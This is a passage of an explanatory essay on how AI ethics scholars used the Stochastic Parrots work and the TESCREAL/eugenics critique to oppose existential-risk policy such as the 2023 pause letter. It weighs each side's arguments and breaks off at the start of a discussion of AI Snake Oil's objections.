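# How AI ethics scholars used the TESCREAL and eugenics critique against existential-risk policy

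## What did the Stochastic Parrots authors say against the 2023 pause letter?

In 2023 and 2024 a group of AI ethics scholars opposed policies based on the fear that artificial intelligence could end humanity. The most prominent of them was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led an ethics team at Google. The scholars argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. They also argued that the fear comes from a family of ideologies descended from eugenics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres named this family TESCREAL. The dispute reached the general press at the end of March 2023, when Gebru and three co-authors answered an open letter that cited their research in its first footnote.

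An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Longtermism holds that making the distant future go better is among the most important things people can do. Asher Kessler, who studies the ideas behind large technology companies, traces longtermism to three sources: the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, effective altruism, and the way people in Silicon Valley talk about technology. Longtermists tend to give great weight to preventing extinction because the future could hold far more people than are alive now, and many of them count AI among the most likely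 causes of extinction.

### The 2021 paper and the departures from Google

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of the quarrel, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone had thought enough about the risks of ever larger language models. These models are trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. BERT, a well-known model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion.

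"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy used to train language models. It cites an earlier estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. It argues that the people harmed by those emissions are seldom the people who use the product. It gives the example of the Maldives, which may be largely under water by 2100 and whose language, Dhivehi, had no comparable model.

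Their next concern was the training data. Younger people and people in rich countries write more of the text on the web, so even a very large collection of it doesn't represent everyone. Bender and colleagues argued that racist and misogynistic views are more common in it than in the population. Larger collections are also harder to document, so developers end up not knowing what their models have learned from. Bender and colleagues proposed budgeting for selecting and documenting data at the start of a project, and building no dataset larger than its makers can document.

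The title comes from a third argument, that a language model is a parrot with an element of chance because it strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. People nonetheless read meaning into the output. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, said in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that the text is seemingly coherent but has "no communicative intent". *Stochastic Parrots* warned, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". The danger it described was that people would be deceived, not that a machine would grow too capable to control.

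Two of the four lost their jobs at Google around the time of the paper. Margaret Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that she joined Google in 2016, founded its Ethical AI team, and later hired Gebru as co-lead. Gebru left in 2020. She says Google fired her, but Rappler reports that the company maintains she left voluntarily. Mitchell had also left by March 2021 and said Google had fired her; UW News described the reasons for both departures as unsettled. Two months later, the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups for under-represented researchers, condemned both dismissals. Mitchell, who appeared on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", later joined the AI company Hugging Face. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on December 2, 2021. Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate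 Way Forward with AI* describes it as a nonprofit that exposes potential harms of AI and supports its own research.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated March 22, 2023, and became public the following week. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. During those months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

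The institute argued for the pause by asking whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace us, and to "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also wanted longer-term regulation, with new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and watermarks to tell real media from synthetic.

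Signatories included the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several ran organisations devoted to existential risk, but many did not, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures by that Friday, and the institute counted 27,565 by early May. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that people had falsely signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and China's president Xi Jinping before the institute began to verify names.

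Musk also funded the letter's publisher. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* noted. His foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations.

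### The statement of March 31, 2023

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied on Friday of the same week in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They open by arguing that the harms of "so-called AI" are happening now and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

DAIR published the statement, but the four did not all work there. Mitchell was at Hugging Face and Bender at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major had been a doctoral student when the paper appeared. Only Gebru and Mitchell had lost jobs at Google. Some reporters mistook all four for DAIR staff, including Coldewey (2023), who also wrongly wrote in the TechCrunch story *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* that Google had pushed them out over the paper.

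The four began by agreeing with a number of the letter's recommendations, and noted that they had proposed some of them in 2021. Fox Business quoted their example, "provenance and watermarking systems", which record where a piece of media came from and mark synthetic media as such. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures and steered discussion towards imagined digital minds.

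By hype, the four meant describing software as a mind, or as having intelligence that competes with a human's, which encourages others to believe that a sentient being stands behind the text. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they wrote that this leads users to trust what a system such as ChatGPT tells them without checking it, and leads the public to credit the system with acts that belong to the company that built it. Accountability, they wrote, lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". This applies the third argument of the 2021 paper to politics. It also explains why they thought the letter harmful as well as mistaken, since in their view warnings about runaway machines spread the confusion that lets companies avoid blame.

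They wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from its publisher, a "longtermist organization" that, as they saw it, envisioned a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. But they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it. In a sentence Coldewey quoted, they called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of systems now in use.

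They listed those harms under three heads, which PC Gamer reprinted:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of companies;
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information people rely on;
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which deepens social inequality.

They wanted regulation that would require companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, require them to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and hold builders responsible for their products' outputs. In its summary, DAIR also calls for preventing exploitative labour practices. The authors also objected to the letter's suggestion that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt". They wrote that the race to build larger systems is not a "preordained path", because companies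 choose to run it for profit and regulation can change their choices.

The four had a good case against the letter on present harms, but they overstated it. The institute did raise propaganda and lost jobs, and it did ask for liability. But it raised the first two as questions about what we might allow machines to do, and it described no harm that a company had already caused. The letter does not mention biased decisions, the workers who label training data, or the people whose writing and pictures the companies had taken. The charge about longtermism is a weaker argument against the letter itself. It may explain the institute's priorities, but a person can fear losing control of AI without caring about trillions of digital people, and many of the signatories probably did. The point about accountability does not depend on anyone's ideology, and it seems the strongest in the statement.

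### What the authors said separately

Bender had already gone through the letter on social media, paragraph by paragraph. She called it "dripping with #Aihype" in a post that Vice quoted. She said the risks she and her co-authors had described were about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information people share and to the natural environment, never about AI that is too powerful. She accepted that the labs were in an out-of-control race, but Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her denying that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. Reuters reported that she called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". She meant the questions about automating all jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control; she was glad that the institute had asked about propaganda. She agreed in substance with the institute on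 liability but disliked the phrase "AI-caused harm" because it leaves out the people who decide to deploy a system.

Gebru objected to the letter's citation of the Stochastic Parrots paper. In a post that NDTV carried, she wrote that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". According to ForkLog, she added that one of the paper's main points was that claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence is itself one of their biggest harms.

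Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4". She also said that the letter's priorities rested on questionable assumptions and benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring existing harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". In her Senate testimony of September 2024, she noted the split over whether to put current harms or long-term existential risk first, but said she believed the solutions were "largely the same". She reasoned that a model is most likely to do things that resemble its training data, whether that means producing images of children or activating weapons while giving deceptive explanations. Researchers who test carefully which data lead to which behaviour could therefore foresee both. Bender's position has changed less. In May 2026 the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab highlighted her comments to the BBC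 that AI companies' warnings about their own products are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

### The institute's reply

Tegmark told Reuters that citing the paper did not imply its authors endorsed the letter: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This is a reasonable rule, but the citation breaks it. The sentence says extensive research has shown that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" (2021) does show risks, but it also argues that language models do not understand language at all, so its authors could hardly endorse that description of AI systems.

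Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, objected too. She agreed with parts of the letter but told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make dangers such as nuclear war and climate change worse. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to plan for unlikely disasters.

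On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute gave a fuller answer in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). Its staff listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage as harms that AI systems of any capacity create. They called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges", and cited their support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control of autonomous weapons. They proposed the total computation used in training as a good proxy for what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, so a pause could apply above some threshold. In response to the charge of hype, they said they were assuming that AGI is possible and may come sooner than many expect, and admitted that they might be wrong.

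The two sides disagreed mainly about that assumption. A letter about controlling systems that rival people at most tasks wastes lawmakers' attention and flatters the companies if such systems are a fantasy, but if they are coming, questions about control are worth asking early, whoever asks them. The four had good evidence that language models mislead people and that their makers had been careless with data. That evidence was much weaker on how capable later systems would become. The charge of hype weakens as systems improve, but the demand that builders answer for their products still holds, because makers of more capable products have more to answer for.

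### Longtermism, but not yet eugenics

The scholars' second argument is hard to find in the statement. None of the passages published by DAIR, Axbom, TechCrunch, PC Gamer and Fox Business mentions TESCREAL or eugenics. The four attacked longtermism for what it leaves out and for the future it imagines, but did not discuss its origins.

Others made that link in the same week. Popular Science reported that critics trace longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement. It also quoted Torres at length, but on a different point. Torres said longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, persuaded billionaires to fund it, and then became frightened by how fast it progressed. Eugenics appears once in the pause letter, in the last footnote, where the Future of Life Institute lists it with human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) as a technology with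 potentially catastrophic effects that society had been able to pause.

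## What does the TESCREAL argument say, and does it hold?

Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement. "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday on April 14, 2024, makes their full case, but Torres had already explained the acronym in a Twitter thread in March 2023. Torres had been making the charge of eugenics since January of that year in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), a series for the news site Truthdig that started with Bostrom and an email he wrote in 1996. The series ended on June 15 with *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), in which Torres wrote that the term came from the then-unpublished paper with Gebru.

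Torres had spent years among longtermists. At Truthdig's public event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, later in 2023, they gave three reasons for leaving: they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, had found the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than they hoped, and had read about utopian movements that turned violent. Gebru said she had been interested mainly in eugenics, and that the link was more direct than she expected. The acronym began as shorthand, because each time the two mentioned Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had joined the Extropians in the 1990s and had helped to found longtermism.

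### The seven ideologies

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper, gives dates and names for each ideology in the TESCREAL bundle.

| Ideology | What its adherents hold | Origin and leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, and eventually become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; Bostrom and Max More lead the modern movement |
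| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit through technology and free markets | More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will surpass people and transform history, and we should help it happen | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel published a manifesto in 2010 |
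| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many members conclude that AI matters most | Yudkowsky founded the web forum LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill and Toby Ord; the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011 |
| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

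Torres described transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as the part that combines the others into one view of what the future should be.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, traces the first to Francis Galton, who wrote in the decades after Darwin. Its followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children, and wanted to stop people they considered unfit from having any. Followers of the second wave hope to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology.

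Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics. He wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says that he developed transhumanism while president, but he wrote about it two years before he took office. The mistake matters little, because Huxley was already an outspoken eugenicist when he popularised the word. At the Truthdig event, Torres added that transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", in which individuals, not the state, choose enhancement. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

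Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) shows how the two waves differ. Bostrom briefly considers breeding people for intelligence but sets the idea aside, because it would meet "major political and moral hurdles" and because biotechnology would work faster. He then discusses genetic selection as one possible route to greater intelligence. This is second-wave thinking by Gebru and Torres's definition. But their definition also covers people who would never interfere with anyone's freedom to have children, and that interference is a large part of what made the first wave monstrous.

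Transhumanism and Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, have a well-established descent from eugenics. The connection is much less clear for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty, or for the rationalists' interest in probability and bias. Gebru and Torres link these two movements to the others mainly through people who belong to several of them.

### When an idea's ancestry counts against it

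Proving that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics would not settle whether they are wrong. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, describe genetics and eugenics as having evolved together. Statistics has a similar past. *How statistical is eugenics?* explains that people invented many of its basic tools to make eugenic arguments scientifically credible, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, recommends an article on this history. A eugenicist worked out how to calculate correlations, but that does not make them less accurate. Machine learning depends on statistics, and Gebru rightly uses statistics in her own work on biased systems.

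The same method of tracing ideas to their origins can be used against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about secular religion to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. If those origins do not refute their argument, then a link to Huxley's ideas does not refute the people they criticise.

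An idea's history does matter if the idea still relies on the assumptions of its predecessors. Someone who ranks people by a single inherited quantity called intelligence, and thinks the world needs more of those at the top, has kept a premise of first-wave eugenics along with its faults. An idea's history is also a good reason to check for unnoticed prejudice. But the fear that companies will lose control of a very capable AI system doesn't depend on any such premise. Whether that fear is justified depends on how the systems behave and how well their makers can restrain them, and Huxley's opinions are not evidence on either point.

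### Shared people and inherited attitudes

Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that something objectionable has survived. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their evidence that the movements overlap is good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s and became central to several later movements, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movements also share donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, and Gebru pointed out that members of the movements attend the same conferences.

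The ideas reached the companies too. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026) quotes Altman crediting Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman has also suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants".

For the persistence of discriminatory attitudes, they cite several kinds of material:

- On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and other members worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists.
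- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones.
- Leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people's "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only those above 120 could gain any.

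The scoring system is the most telling of these, because an organisation tried it out and it ranked people by IQ as part of judging their worth to the cause. The messages from 1996 are ugly, but they are evidence about some members of a mailing list nearly three decades before the paper.

Torres said at the Truthdig event that such attitudes "show up everywhere" once you start looking for them. But looking for examples cannot show how common the attitudes are, or whether they are more common among effective altruists than among other academics, investors or programmers. Gebru and Torres's examples show that some influential people hold these attitudes, which is bad enough, but they don't establish the claim that the attitudes are pervasive.

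A longtermist with no prejudice could still reach some conclusions that look prejudiced. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, as saying that it matters substantially more to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. His argument rests on people's effect on the distant future, not on heredity, so critics can attack it directly without tracing it to Galton's eugenics.

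### The charge against AGI

Gebru and Torres conclude that AGI is a eugenic project, an attempt to create a superior being. Their best evidence is Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", co-wrote the first book on it, and wanted what he called "transhuman AGI". They concede that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views or do not know how close they are to them, but claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

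The ideologies clearly influenced people who founded the companies, but it is hard to know how much they still drive the AI race. In the Stochastic Parrots statement, Gebru and her co-authors had attributed that race to the pursuit of profit, which would keep it going even if no transhumanists were involved. At the Truthdig event, Gebru answered that ideology and profit fit together, because a billionaire who is told he must save humanity need not worry about how he treats his workers. That may well be true of some billionaires, but it makes ideology one cause among several.

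Gebru and Torres also draw a conclusion about engineering, writing in the paper's abstract (reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society) that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can list the conditions that a system with a defined purpose will meet and test it against them, but they can't make such a list for a system offered for any task. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and want researchers to build well-defined ones instead.

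This is a strong argument, though it does not rule out every useful test. For example, evaluators can check whether a general system will help a novice make a weapon, even if they can't certify it for every use. The argument also does not depend on the history of eugenics. And it gives some support to people Gebru and Torres oppose, such as Yudkowsky, who says that, with our current understanding, nobody can build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity. Someone who believes that no test could show an AGI to be safe has a reason to take him more seriously.

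### The arithmetic of future people

Torres's most serious complaint about longtermism concerns its numbers. By one estimate, the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. About 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty, a measure that takes in more than low income. Suppose that a project would cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰. The expected gain is

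10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives,

which is about 770 million times the number of people in poverty. Anyone who simply multiplies must prefer the project to ending poverty, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anybody.

Bostrom makes a similar calculation in a passage that global dis:connect quotes, where he values cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. The cut is one part in 10²⁰ and the gain is 10²⁰ lives, so his result needs only 10⁴⁰ future people. Replacing the larger estimate with a far more cautious one therefore doesn't remove the problem.

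But the case for worrying about AI can do without future people altogether. About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected toll is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths,

and a policy that removed a tenth of that risk would save 8 million lives in expectation. No one has to value digital people, or want to colonise space, to think that worth some effort. This version also behaves sensibly when the odds are tiny. Cutting the risk to living people by one part in 10⁴⁰ saves far less than a billionth of a life, so nobody would neglect the poor for it.

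The main question is whether the chance of a hostile superintelligence is nearer to 1% or to nothing, and multiplying that chance by the stakes can't settle it. Gebru recalled that, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, an acquaintance had told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan denies that people now reason this way. Brennan says that those who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives around odds of one in a billion. Philosophers in these movements mostly treat such calculations as a paradox to be solved, called Pascal's mugging.

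Brennan concludes that the dispute is over facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". For instance, Ord's estimate that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction would lead a longtermist to do more about it than most people do. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Brennan is mostly right, but philosophy does matter when the interests of present and future people conflict. Bostrom has called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who believes that could accept great suffering now for a slightly safer future, which someone who counts only the living could not accept. Torres has a good case against longtermism in this strict form, but it doesn't extend to policies to reduce the risk from AI, which people can support on either view.

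### One movement or several?

Brennan's main objection is that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs in the bundle holds them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan does think the concept has some use. Republicans and Democrats disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. Knowing that they share these assumptions helps an outsider follow their quarrel.

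The TESCREAL label does not tell an outsider what policy a person supports, because it covers people who want opposite laws. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Andreessen opposes delay because he thinks AI could save the sick and the hungry, and he holds people who slow it down responsible for deaths. Torres places both men in the bundle, along with the "effective accelerationists", who want rapid and unregulated development, and calls their disagreements family disputes. Torres and Gebru attribute the split to different estimates of the chance that AGI kills everyone. But that estimate is most of what a lawmaker needs to decide whether to allow a training run, and the label leaves it out. Torres, the bundle's best-known critic, also supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, which is close to Yudkowsky's policy.

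James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, go further than Brennan. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they call the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They were still arguing against the acronym in July 2025, on the Bungacast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. Calling the concept a conspiracy theory goes too far, because conspiracy theories suppose secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres rely on published essays, public conferences and reported donations, which do connect many of the people they name. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger point about incompatible beliefs, because libertarian Extropians and effective altruists who ask governments to regulate AI can know each other well and still want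 different things.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the term is relatively new and increasingly used, that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and often racist. Torres defended the tone but didn't answer Lazar's historical point. If researchers also pursued general machine intelligence for other reasons, eugenics explains less of the field than the paper's title suggests.

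The objectors have a weaker answer to Torres's fear of violence. Torres thinks that a vision of paradise, combined with the belief that ends justify means, could lead people to do terrible things. Brennan replies that Torres has mistaken philosophers' thought experiments for plans, and that what Torres has found these movements doing is fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists. But in April 2026, prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The accused had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. One case can't establish a pattern, but it makes Torres's worry harder to dismiss. That worry, however, is about people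 who expect an apocalypse, whatever their views on eugenics.

### Torres's own expectation of extinction

Torres, who makes the TESCREAL argument, now also warns of extinction. In the same interview of May 2026, Torres said that any attempt to reach the utopia these movements imagine would end in human extinction. Even in the best outcome of the race to AGI, they said, "our species is sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Gebru had a different emphasis in 2023, when she told the Truthdig audience not to believe the hype about superintelligence and to watch the dangers of systems already in use.

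Torres and Yudkowsky mean partly different things by extinction. Yudkowsky fears a machine that its makers fail to control. Torres fears that too, but also counts it as extinction if the makers succeed and posthumans or digital minds replace us. Brennan objects to describing transhumanists as pro-extinction, and calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan argues that a digital copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan, so a person who becomes one has not died. Brennan says Torres is entitled to disagree, but that this is a dispute about what makes someone the same person over time, which neither the history of eugenics nor any test of an AI system will settle.

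## Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

The critics' other main argument is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. This distraction claim does not depend on where longtermism came from. Before the pause letter, Gebru (2022) made a similar argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, complaining that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems. She made her fullest case at the Truthdig event in 2023, with claims about attention, responsibility, money and the people involved. The evidence for these four claims is uneven.

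### Attention

Gebru thinks famous scientists who fear a machine takeover make the harms she studies look trivial. Her example was Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in spring 2023 to warn about AI. She told the Truthdig audience that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he called them "minuscule" compared to his.

Hinton's actual words were milder. In CNN's transcript (2023), Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had done more to stand behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. That is close to true by definition, since a biased hiring tool can't end humanity. But Tapper had asked about supporting colleagues, and on that Hinton said only that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

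Margaret Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure, according to Fortune (2023). Meredith Whittaker, another critic who had left Google, told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings generally came from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that it was notable whose concerns seemed easy to ignore. This is a fair complaint about whom journalists and companies listen to. It would be just as fair if Hinton had left Google to warn about bias, so it does not show that talk of extinction pushed the other warnings aside.

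### Responsibility

Gebru also argues that fear of powerful machines lets their makers avoid blame, a point made earlier in the Stochastic Parrots statement. In an interview quoted in Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’* (2023), she said that talk of models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". The builder can then say that the tool is very powerful and nobody knows what it will do, to which she answered, "it's you that's the problem".

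At the Truthdig event, she gave examples of the harms that talk of existential risk hides. Workers in Kenya had filtered ChatGPT's outputs, and one said that five months of this work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. OpenAI had released a tool to detect text written by ChatGPT, then quietly withdrew it, while people were using similar tools to accuse students of cheating, sometimes falsely. She wanted ordinary agencies to regulate AI companies as they would any other corporation. Companies would have to prove that they had not trained on stolen data, and people would have to opt in before a company could use their data.

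The detector is a good example of harm caused by exaggeration, but a company can oversell a detector without mentioning existential risk. Gebru's point is strongest when a company uses the mystery of its own product as an excuse. A court or regulator can reject that excuse whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

### Money and power

Gebru said people in the TESCREAL movements had been on the fringe ten years earlier, when other researchers could laugh at them or avoid them. By 2023 they were at the forefront of funding, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She said Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in these movements, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She gave Musk as an example of a donor whom the ideology excused, and said his company faced a large racial discrimination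 case in California over its treatment of workers.

When a few rich people put large sums into a field, they gain power over it. But an investor in Anthropic would probably not otherwise have paid for research on false arrests. The money Gebru describes shows who controls AI development, but it is weak evidence of whether work on present harms lost funding.

### The people who warn and the people who build

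Gebru's last claim is that "it's the same people" who promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she said these people imagine AGI as a god if you build it the right way and a devil if you build it the wrong way. At the Truthdig event, she described a cycle that began when Musk and Thiel helped fund DeepMind, an early AGI company. After Google bought it, Musk and others founded OpenAI to make AGI safely, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic for much the same reason.

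Gebru was wrong to say that Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, "the next day". Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reported the announcement on July 12, 2023, sixteen weeks after the date on the letter. But Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes a Nevada filing that registered the company on March 9, thirteen days before that date. The true order of events makes Musk look worse, because he had already registered an AI company when he asked others to pause, and he announced it before the six-month pause he had asked for would have ended. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival company, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk's signature.

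Musk is her best case, but the claim does not fit everyone. Hinton had left his company, and he told CNN he had not signed the letter because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. Gebru herself said that neither he nor Yoshua Bengio had belonged to the TESCREAL movements. She attributed Hinton's change of mind to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's to his conversations with Max Tegmark. That may be how they came to their views, but it does not establish whether the views are right.

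### The same complaint without eugenics

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made a version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Among present harms, they list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that managers use to underpay workers. They accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". For example, nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI would not disclose the data. Bender and Hanna want lawmakers to rely instead on peer-reviewed research into actual harms.

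This was a reasonable demand, and companies still publish much that outsiders can't check. But Bender and Hanna also rest their case on the claims that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and that an all-powerful machine going rogue is a fantasy. If those claims are wrong, a regulator who looks at dangerous capabilities is not being misdirected.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan relied less on such a claim. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed with the pause letter that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI. Their objection was that for each risk the letter chose a speculative version and ignored the one already hurting people:

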